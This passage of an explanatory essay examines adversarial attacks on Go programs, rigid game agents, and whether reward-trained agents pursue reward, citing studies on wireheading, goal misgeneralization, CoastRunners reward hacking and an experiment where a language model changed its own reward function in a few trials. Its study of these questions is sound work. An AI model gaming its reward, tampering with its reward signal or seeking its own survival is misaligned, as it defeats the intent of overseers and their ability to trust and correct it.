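The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and what they enclose, but human players find them all about equally easy to defend against. Each time, the network learned to handle the kind it had practised but remained vulnerable to the next.

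Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. Most versions of Go forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. In the "gift attack", KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repetition forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids, but the network failed to connect the rule with the consequences of its own move.

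Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may settle on a faulty way of judging groups that neither side ever punishes. But experiments by Ju, Wu and colleagues in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation. The team trained networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and tested them on 24 of the games Wang and colleagues had published. On their measure, the attack had a 70.44% chance of success against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.91% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Large rings are presumably rare in human games as well, so the common cause may be that networks train on too few of them.

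A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that training could remove, or it might have many small errors, so that someone could always find another. For rings, the results of the nine rounds of training support the second possibility. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. No one seems to have published a test of a newer KataGo network against a freshly trained attacker, so it's unclear whether the versions in use in 2026 still have the fault.

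### A drawn chess position that looks lost

In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which the physicist Roger Penrose helped set up to study human consciousness, published this position as a puzzle. Capital letters mark White's pieces, and White is to move.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
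   a b c d e f g h
```

By the values that chess teachers give the pieces, Black has 33 points and White has 4. The position is nevertheless a draw, and a few observations are enough to prove it:

1. Black's queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves. Black's king has none either, because White's pawn on c6 guards the only free square next to it.
2. Only the three bishops can move, and all of them are on dark squares, where bishops that start there must stay.
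3. White's king and pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them.
4. White can keep moving the king diagonally from one light square to another until 50 moves by each side have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw.

A program that evaluates positions largely by the pieces and then searches ahead misjudges this one, because Black remains far ahead in every line it examines and the draw appears only after 100 single moves. Playing White, it may therefore take the rook on b5 with a pawn, which loses because Black's queen recaptures with check and escapes. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose described the chess computer Deep Thought making this kind of mistake in a similar position.

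*Diversifying AI* (2023), which used AlphaZero to look for more varied play, includes positions derived from Penrose's. In one, a single bishop and four pawns on the f-file replace the three bishops. A comment on this position says that Stockfish "does not understand that this is a draw" and suggests that engines may become confused once the material advantage is large enough.

Stockfish's developers say in their announcement of a later engine, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". A fortress is a position the weaker side can hold because the opponent cannot break through. The developers credit changes to the search, including a method that corrects evaluations using patterns the search has found. They give no figures for fortresses and no result for the Penrose position. Stockfish isn't a self-play program in AlphaZero's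 sense, but its network trains on evaluations from Leela, which is a self-play program.

This failure is evidence against the engine's understanding of chess more than against its skill. An engine playing White could rate its position as hopeless and still draw by moving its king back and forth because it found nothing better. It would lack the argument about the colours of the squares, which covers every continuation at once. A person who has followed that argument can also work out that a fourth bishop on a dark square would change nothing, while one on a light square could attack White's pawns.

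### New rules and new aims

Tomašev and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch for each chess variant they explored in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. In one variant, "torpedo" chess, a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere, and in one of their games a white pawn moves from b6 to b8 and becomes a queen. A grandmaster could start playing this variant a minute after hearing the rule, though not very well at first.

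The retraining doesn't by itself show that the original network would have failed, but AlphaZero's search formula shows how it could. Suppose a programmer changes the simulator and the legal-move filter but keeps the old weights. The network never had to rate a pawn's jump from b6, because the filter always removed it. If the network gives the jump a probability of 0.001, the jump's score after 800 simulations is only about 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or 0.035. As long as some other move keeps an average evaluation above that, the search never tries the jump, even though the simulator would promote the pawn to a queen.

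A change of aim causes a different problem. Suppose that whoever completes a line in noughts and crosses now loses, and X is to move in the familiar position:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

The top right square, which used to win, now loses at once. The middle right also loses, because O can take the bottom left and leave X only the top right. The bottom left, which used to be the losing move, now leads to a draw. A network trained on the normal game would still prefer the top right. AlphaZero's search could correct this if it were given new scoring code, because it can reach the end of the game from here and apply the new scoring. In chess, the search usually can't reach the end, so it would have to rely on value estimates that the network learned under the old aim.

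Tests on the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, are more direct. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method without self-play, and then shifted the paddle. The change disrupted the agents' play, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agents had not learned how actions control the paddle and how the paddle controls the ball. The researchers' own system, which learns explicit cause-and-effect rules about objects, averaged 36 points on the normal game and 41 with the shifted paddle. However, it had the advantage of receiving a list of the objects on the screen.

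Even well-trained agents can fail when a game changes. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 points in Breakout but failed on altered versions with the same dynamics. Training it further on a new version took at least as long as training from random weights. In a driving game, an agent trained on the first levels scored 0 on the later ones.

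These results count against grasp of the domain, since the agents' knowledge of the game didn't carry over when the game changed slightly. The best-known comparison for grasp of the task is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), which uses Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The paper points out that someone who has learned to play can immediately try for the lowest possible score, aim to beat a friend by a narrow margin, or touch every floe exactly once. An agent trained only to maximise the score would generally need retraining for each of these aims, though, like AlphaZero's network, it has no input that could tell it about the new aim.

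### Strangers at the card table

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints. Self-play agents do very well when they play with copies of themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that one such agent averaged 23.99 points with copies of itself, but 20.99 with agents from training runs that differed only in their random numbers. The 20.99 is a favourable figure because the researchers had picked the agent that did best with unfamiliar partners.

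Agents that train together can fail with unfamiliar partners because they develop a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Suppose one player must tell another whether to play the left or the right card, and can say only "blue" or "red". In half of the training runs, agents learn to use blue for left, and in the other half they learn to use blue for right. Agents from the same run always succeed together. Agents from different runs succeed only when their codes match, so their average success rate is 50%.

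*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) found the same problem in 30 training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi. The "Other-Play" method is meant to prevent arbitrary codes. It trains each agent with partners who see the colours shuffled, so no code can depend on a particular colour. This helps with two players, but other conventions can still develop. In three-player games reported in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.98 points with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players.

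Hanabi agents that misunderstand each other may still be able to communicate, since two bridge players who learned different bidding systems would have the same problem. But bridge players know that a bid is a convention, so they ask about it beforehand or become suspicious when their partner's bids stop making sense. The Hanabi agent learned what "blue" means the same way it learned that a 2 follows a 1, and nothing in its training distinguished the convention from the rule. The failure therefore counts against its grasp of the domain, because the agent treats its partner's habit as a fixed feature of the game.

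Self-play doesn't always produce such codes. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), which reads the state of the game as text, trained by self-play and still did about as well with separately trained copies as with itself. Playing with unfamiliar partners remained difficult enough that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) used Hanabi as a standard test.

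A related habit may explain why KataGo, as Shin noticed, takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A losing human player looks for moves that the opponent might answer wrongly. KataGo learned by playing against an opponent as strong as itself, so such moves rarely worked.

### Whether people would do better

People also have blind spots. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand chess. The Go experiments were also one-sided, because Wang and colleagues could train an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, while KataGo could not learn from its losses. If someone could do this to a human professional, they might find positions that professionals misjudge just as badly.

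An exploitable weakness is poor evidence that a player lacks understanding, and the player's response to correction is a better test. Kramnik would have recognised his mistake as soon as someone pointed to the square, and Tseng and colleagues note that it's easy to tell novices how to defend against the rings. KataGo's networks were trained on a great many examples and still didn't learn a rule that covered the next kind of ring.

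The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a more general objection in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Linguists distinguish what speakers know about their language from what they manage to say when tired or distracted, and Firestone argues that the same distinction should apply to machines. A machine may fail a test because of an incidental limit on what it can perceive or do. To compare people and machines fairly, researchers should put both under similar limits before concluding that the machine lacks an ability.

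The objection is strongest for Breakout. If the network can't locate the paddle at an unfamiliar height, it might have learned what a paddle does to a ball but be unable to apply that knowledge. Agents also failed on versions of the game with the same dynamics, which makes faulty perception a serious alternative to Kansky and colleagues' diagnosis. To help decide between the two explanations, experimenters could give the later layers the activations that normally represent a paddle in the right place and see whether the agent starts hitting the ball again.

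The objection is weaker for KataGo. It receives the exact board position, so faulty perception can't explain its failures, and searching up to ten million visits per move didn't reliably prevent them. Its value estimate was wrong as well as its moves. Leela computes some lines that it doesn't play, and KataGo might similarly have a correct concept of a surrounded group that something else keeps it from using, but nobody has found one.

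### Agents trained on many games

Most of the programs in this section trained on one game with one aim, which may explain some of their rigidity. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Each agent received as input a goal built from simple conditions, such as being near a purple cube or keeping an opponent in view. The final agents had played about 700,000 different games. Without further training, they could make progress on almost every test task that a person could do, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that the team had kept out of training.

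This is evidence for grasp of the task, because the agent pursues each new goal with unchanged weights, using what it already knows about moving around and handling objects. (Whether the goal it pursues is quite the one its trainers had in mind is a further question.)

Rules can vary as well. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team hid some rules from an agent called AdA, such as what appears when two objects touch. AdA had several attempts at each task, with a memory that carried over between them, while its weights stayed fixed. It experimented in the early attempts, used what it had found in the later ones, and improved about as quickly as human players. A Breakout agent with this training might well notice within a few seconds that the paddle had moved. More recent agents such as DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) can follow instructions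 in ordinary language, even in some video games they have not trained on, but they rely on a large language model for much of this.

XLand and AdA show that learning from rewards does not inevitably produce agents that fail when rules or aims change. They show less about how widely such agents can adapt, because the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks or were made by people using its building blocks. A person playing Frostbite can try to touch every floe exactly once as soon as a friend suggests it, but an XLand agent could be given that goal only if its designers had provided the conditions needed to express it.

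## What a reward-trained agent is trying to achieve

An XLand agent receives its goal as an input. AlphaZero's network and the Generals.io agent receive no such input, and people often say that programs like these are "merely optimising a reward signal". That phrase can mean any of the following:

- Training selected the agent for reward. The procedure kept changing the weights in directions that raised the average reward.
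- The agent predicts reward. Its value estimate matches the rewards that games go on to produce.
- The agent pursues reward. It represents the reward itself and chooses its moves in order to get it.

The claim about selection holds for any successful reinforcement learner, since it only describes the method. Most strong game programs also predict reward well, but a prediction needn't influence the moves. The Generals.io agent's value estimate is used only during training, to judge whether a game went better than expected. Programmers could then delete the estimate without changing how the agent plays.

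Only the claim that the agent pursues reward describes an aim, and the word "merely" doesn't really fit it. An agent that represented its reward and worked out how to get it would know more about its situation than most game programs do.

### Different aims behind the same moves

Here is the familiar noughts-and-crosses position, with X to move:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

If X takes the top right square, the scoring code detects three crosses in a row and outputs +1. The training program stores that number in a memory cell, where the learning procedure reads it. One agent could aim at three in a row, another at a +1 from the scoring code, and a third at a high number in the memory cell, however it gets there.

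Agents aiming for the line, the +1 or the stored number all take the top right square. They would choose the same moves throughout ordinary training, because the three always occur together. We couldn't tell the agents apart from a perfect record or an accurate value estimate either.

Experimenters could do so by separating these events, as long as the agents can find out about the change. Suppose each agent can read the scoring code and a list of available commands.

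| The agent aims at | Ordinary game | Whoever completes a line loses | A new command ends the game and writes 100 into the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | Top right | Top right | Top right |
| A +1 from the scoring code | Top right | Bottom left, which leads to a draw | Top right |
| A high number in the cell | Top right | Bottom left | The new command |

A program that looks up stored moves would also play top right in every column, although it has no goal. To test whether an agent aims at three in a row, experimenters could add a new way of making a line, such as a command that slides a cross to a neighbouring square, and see whether the agent uses it when doing so would win sooner.

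*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws a related distinction between the reward an agent earns and what its designers wanted. It tests agents in small worlds, scores them on a performance measure hidden from them, and compares that score with the reward they earned.

### The "reward is enough" debate

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest claims for reward. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could require an agent to understand tides, persuade people to help, or start a company.

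"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as one of its main examples. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned all of these abilities together from a single reward at the end of each game.

The hypothesis explains how an agent might acquire skill and a grasp of the domain. It doesn't imply that the agent represents reward, because behaviour can maximise a quantity that the agent knows nothing about. The hypothesis also depends on the environment. In noughts and crosses, a player that looks up its moves in a table of 4,520 stored moves earns as much reward as any player could. Silver and colleagues' argument needs a world too varied for any stock of prepared behaviour to cover, and they admit that they can't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn there.

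Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless. One reason to suspect this is that a suitably chosen reward can describe any behaviour. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they mean something stronger, that abilities will appear even when nobody chose the reward to produce them. That makes the hypothesis more substantial, but it is still a conjecture. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) rejects it for abilities including knowledge, perception and language.

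Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every aim to one number. They accept that a game like Go may have a single clear objective, but argue that an agent that has only ever observed its current reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes significantly.

One proposal is to give the agent several rewards at once and let it learn about all of them, including those that don't currently count. A noughts-and-crosses agent could learn separately how to complete rows, how to complete columns and how to finish quickly. If its users then wanted it to win with a column, it could change its play almost immediately. That would come close to understanding the task, although its designers would have chosen the possible aims.

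Adding several aims together as a weighted sum can also rule out the strategy the user wants. Suppose one strategy scores 10 for attack and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If the two weights sum to 1, the balanced strategy always totals 4, while at least one of the others totals 5 or more. An agent that maximizes the total will therefore never choose the balanced strategy, whatever the weights.

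### An agent that takes over its own reward

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what an ideal agent would do if it could control its own reward. The agents in the paper are mathematical idealisations that no computer could run. They learn about their environment and choose the action with the highest expected future utility. The environment may contain a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The reinforcement learner's utility is its reward, which arrives as part of the observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

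The agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than p × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes that the agent would get the maximum if there were no box. The first amount exceeds the second once

p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time p passes 2/3, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until p is about 0.91.

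An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box if its goal concerns what it observes. A noughts-and-crosses agent whose goal was to *see* three crosses in a row would program the box to show them. An agent that tries to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Ring and Orseau found that only an agent seeking knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from invented observations. They also argue that if the environment can alter an agent's code, the reinforcement learner will behave much like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

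*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's remedy of defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants three crosses to *be* in a row gains nothing by faking its observations, though it does need an accurate model.

Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement learner as an agent that pursues reward, which leaves open whether training with rewards would produce such an agent.

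### Why training on reward may produce another aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward-trained agent usually wouldn't be trying to get reward. On his account, a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so shapes how the agent makes decisions. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if those thoughts were already helping to produce the behaviour.

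Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but that isn't what most people care about.

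Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, the imagined agents that aim at the +1 and at the memory cell are reward optimisers, while the one that aims at three in a row is not. He later limited the essay's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a world model, such as the one used to train the Generals.io agent.

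A reply in the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even there. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses its preference.

A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained on the same choice. It sees its past rewards, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. Once trained, it switches levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights no longer change. The reply concludes that a training method that does not represent reward as a goal has produced a network that optimises reward.

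The example shows that an agent can use reward as information about what to do next. It is weaker evidence that the network pursues reward, because, according to the reply, a simple rule like "keep the same lever while it gives reward, otherwise switch" could replace the network. The example has only two levers, so it can't be used to test whether the network would choose reward over a completed task.

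Another answer in the thread says that AlphaZero optimises reward because its search picks the moves with the highest expected result. The answer describes random playouts to the end of the game, which the original AlphaGo used and AlphaZero does not, but its main point still holds. The earlier example with reversed scoring showed that the search reliably follows new scoring code only where it can reach the end of the game. In those positions, AlphaZero's network and search together behave like the agent that aims at the +1. They could never behave like the agent that aims at the memory cell, because the simulator contains only the game and the search cannot consider changing anything else.

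Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but that its goal is generally not to maximise the reward signal.

### What trained agents turned out to pursue

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent earned its reward by collecting it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

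Training had selected this agent for getting reward, but it pursued something that had only coincided with reward. It isn't clear whether it was heading for the end wall or had simply learned to keep moving right. Nothing in the original training levels indicated that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't, so a person who had to guess from the same experience might also get it wrong.

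In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that earned plenty of reward in a boat-racing game but failed to do what people wanted. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

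In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define a substitute for the true reward as "unhackable" if raising the expected substitute can never lower the expected true reward. Points in CoastRunners fail this condition because circling raises them and stops the boat making progress. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such faults can arise because reward functions often mix people's final goals with the means to them. Hitting targets on the way round the course was perhaps one such means.

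The agent may have been pursuing points, or it may have been steering the boat towards the targets that produced them. The boat's behaviour doesn't show which. To test this, experimenters could leave the targets in place, stop them from scoring, and give the agent some way to notice the change.

Self-play can work without a fixed reward for each result. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020), Schmidt, Moran and colleagues modified AlphaZero so that users only have to rank the possible outcomes, for example by placing a quick win above a slow one. After each game, the program compares the outcome with those of recent self-play games, and the reward is the share of those outcomes that the new one beats. Early in training, a slow win might beat 70% of recent outcomes and earn 0.7. Once the agents have learned to win faster, the same win might beat only 40% and earn 0.4.

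The reward keeps changing, so the network predicts the chances of a win, a loss and a draw, and the number of moves left, instead of the reward itself. A separate calculation converts these predictions into a value using the current rewards. Selection for reward can therefore produce an agent whose network neither predicts nor pursues reward.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on a small game in which two chess kings try to get past each other on a 3 × 9 board. Agents trained with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1 were slow to learn not to let time run out in winning positions. In lost positions, they never learned to hold out as long as possible, because their reward was the same for a quick loss as for a slow one. The agent trained on rankings started more slowly, since it first needed some games to compare, but it learned to play optimally in about the time AlphaZero takes.

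### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or may only be pressing out of habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets away from the lever, which put them off the pellets. When the rats were tested with the lever again, pressing it delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn from the test that it led to food they now disliked. They still pressed less than rats that had no reason to dislike the pellets.

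To do this, a rat has to represent that pressing produces pellets and combine that with its new dislike of them. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. Adams also found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing despite the illness. They had presumably stopped wanting the pellets, but their pressing no longer depended on wanting them.

The same test works for game agents. Suppose that completing a row and completing a column both earned +1 in training. Experimenters then show the agent finished boards on which a row earns 0, without letting it make any moves. Finally, they give it this position, with X to move:

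```
 O | X | O
 X | X | .
 O | . | .
```

X can complete the middle row by taking the middle right square, or the middle column by taking the bottom middle square. An agent with a world model can predict the board each move produces and apply what it has just learned about rows. It completes the column at the first opportunity.

An agent without a world model might store one number for each move in each position, say 1.0 for completing this row and 0.8 for completing the column. Seeing finished boards changes neither number, so it completes the row. A standard method called Q-learning would correct the stored number only after the agent had played the move, by a fraction of this error:

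R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent just received, and Q(s, a) is the stored number for the move it made. Q(s′, a′) is the number for the best move in the next position. Multiplying by γ reduces that number slightly, because later rewards count for less. Here the game is over, so that term is zero and the error is 0 − 1.0 = −1.0. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the stored number falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. The agent completes the row three more times before it switches to the column.

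Neural networks complicate the test because training one on finished boards changes weights it also uses for earlier positions, which alone might shift its moves a little. MuZero has a world model but could still fail, because its training doesn't require the hidden state it predicts for a finished board to match the one it computes from the board itself. What it learns about real boards might therefore not carry over to predicted ones. AlphaZero would pass if its programmers changed the scoring code to give rows their new value, but it wouldn't have learned that value itself.

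An agent can also pass a devaluation test without a built-in world model. According to a participant in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the recurrent network in the lever example could learn to use an input that indicates which lever gives reward, and would then switch levers without a single failure. Other networks develop part of a world model during training, as the Sokoban agents did. The result of a devaluation test therefore depends on what an agent has learned, which we can't tell from the name of its training method.

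### Whether a history of learning gives an agent goals

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a lower standard for having a goal. His *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action depends on a certain kind of learning. For example, a bird that likes red pellets learns to peck when its visual system is in a particular state, and it learns this partly because that state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, learning to peck in this way is enough to make the pecking an action.

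Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, meets the same conditions. Some pattern inside it occurs with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to output "panda" because of that correlation, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

Butlin therefore adds that an agent must produce its outputs because they contribute to success over a whole episode, for instance by making later rewards available. AlexNet can't do this, since its answer to one picture has no effect on the next and its training supplies the correct answer each time. Reinforcement learners can meet this condition. In noughts and crosses, for example, creating a fork brings no immediate reward, but Q-learning raises the value it assigns to the winning move, and then the value of the fork that led to it. On his view, the agent makes forks because they lead to reward, so it has a goal even if it would fail the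 devaluation test.

AlphaZero's network is harder to classify. It learns to predict how often the search tries each move, much as AlexNet learns to predict image labels, and arguably only the search chooses moves because of where they lead. The network and search together meet Butlin's standard more clearly than the network alone.

Butlin's account gives a good reason to distinguish game agents from image classifiers, but it is less helpful for deciding which goal an agent has. In ordinary noughts and crosses, the same moves produced the completed line, the +1 and the number in the memory cell, so each explains equally well why training preserved those moves.

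His standard is also weaker than acting for a reason in the usual sense. An agent that still completes rows after they have lost their value does so because completing rows was rewarded in the past. That history explains the move, but the agent can't drop the move when rows stop being valuable. An agent that passes the devaluation test has something closer to a reason of its own, because its choice depends on what it now expects the move to achieve.

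*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) is more generous, arguing that agents without a world model can have intentions. It acknowledges that this conflicts with the ordinary idea that intention involves planning and some knowledge of causes. The two positions may differ mainly in what they mean by "intention", since both could accept that such an agent keeps completing the row.

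### Recent evidence from language models

Turner returned to the subject on his website, TurnTrout, after language models trained with rewards began to game their tests. He distinguishes earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend from trying to raise the reward for its own sake. As evidence that models rarely do the second, he cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

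This is evidence against a strong general drive to seize the reward, but the experiment tested only tampering. A model could also choose ordinary actions to get reward, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, doubted that his distinction is natural. If a model has to make a function return a low value and alters the function itself, it could be either exploiting a badly worded task or tampering with its reward.

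Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that an agent would acquire other aims first because it hasn't learned about reward early in training. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. The prediction would fail if a model trained in the standard way tried to influence its own reward signal, and chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

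His original argument still applies to AlphaZero's network, which began with random weights and had no concept of reward for training to strengthen.

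## The difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it

An agent can conform to a game's rules without following them, just as it can win without trying to win. AlphaZero never makes an illegal chess move, but only because its programmers' code removes illegal moves before it chooses. Planets similarly conform to the law of gravity, but we don't usually think of them as following it.

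In §200 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games. They sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game, even having the thoughts that usually go with it. Anyone watching would say they were playing chess. Wittgenstein then imagines that they yell and stamp instead, in a way that suitable rules could translate into a game of chess, and asks what right we would have to call that a game.

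The two people could still be playing chess even though they only make noises, since noughts and crosses can be translated into the number game. But a translation only shows that their behaviour fits the rules of chess. We would want to know how one of them responds when the other stamps at a point where the stamp translates into an illegal move. If the first carries on as before, the rules of chess seem to be our description of the noises rather than something the two people care about.

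### Rules that make a game possible

Searle, building on John Rawls, distinguished two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern something people could do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules make an activity possible. Without the rules of chess there would be no castling or checkmate, only people moving pieces of wood. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, finds both kinds in chess. The rule that players press the clock with the hand that made the move is regulative, and the rule against castling out of check is constitutive.

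García-Carpintero thinks people can break a constitutive rule and still be playing the game, although some philosophers take Searle to mean that they can't. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry is generally believed to have thrown illegal "spitballs" throughout his career. If breaking the rule meant he was no longer playing, neither he nor his teammates were playing baseball in those games. Under American tournament rules for chess, an illegal move stands and the game continues if nobody notices it until each player has made ten more moves. García-Carpintero concludes that constitutive rules state what players must do, so players can break them. He cites Timothy Williamson's observation that it would be pointless to forbid something impossible.

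If that is right, the rules of chess don't forbid AlphaZero anything, because it is unable to make an illegal move. A human player could castle out of check, but the rules forbid it.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle which rule it fits

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and gets it right up to 1000. He then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both that rule and "add 2". Saul Kripke generalized the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by asking what fact about a person makes it true that she was following one rule and not another that fits everything she has done so far.

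A network's training data can fit more than one rule. Suppose a network learns to predict legal chess moves from a million games, none longer than 300 moves. Every game fits the rule that bishops move diagonally, but also the rule that they move diagonally for 300 moves and like rooks after that. Researchers could extend a game to move 301 and see what the network predicts, but this would show only what it does, not which rule it follows. If it predicts a rook's move for a bishop, it may have misapplied the ordinary rule or correctly applied the strange one.

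Even when a program enforces the rules, the standard for a correct answer comes from people. Wittgenstein warns that when we think of a machine as fixing its own future movements, we forget that its parts can bend, break or melt. If a hardware fault made the program let a bishop move like a rook, its programmers would call that a malfunction because they had meant something else.

Wittgenstein himself answers that grasping a rule doesn't always mean choosing an interpretation of it, because any interpretation would itself need interpreting. People show their grasp of a rule in what they call obeying it and going against it. He also argues that a person follows a signpost only if there is a custom, a regular use of signposts. Training can explain how someone came to react to a signpost in a certain way, but without that custom the reaction doesn't count as following it.

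### Behaviour that training has shaped

In a 1974 passage that the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* reproduces, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars describes "pattern-governed behaviour", which lies between accidental conformity and deliberate obedience. Such behaviour shows a pattern because training has reinforced what fits the pattern and extinguished what doesn't, not because anyone producing the behaviour intends the pattern. A small child who says "the dogs are" rather than "the dogs is" may never have thought about plurals, but she gets it right because of her training.

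This description fits the habits of good play that self-play produces. An agent takes winning squares because training strengthened that tendency. But the rules of noughts and crosses don't require a player to take a winning square. Whether the description also fits the rules themselves depends on a detail of the training.

Training changes the raw score behind each move in proportion to π − p, the search's probability minus the network's. If the program filters out illegal moves before comparing the two, an occupied square has probability 0 in both, so its raw score is not corrected and could stay high forever. If the program instead compares the search's probabilities with the network's unfiltered ones, and the network gives an occupied square 0.6, the difference is −0.6 and the score falls. MuZero needs to learn the second way because it has no filter deeper in its search. Its avoidance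 of illegal moves is therefore pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, although it was never penalized for playing one.

### Refusing to accept a violation

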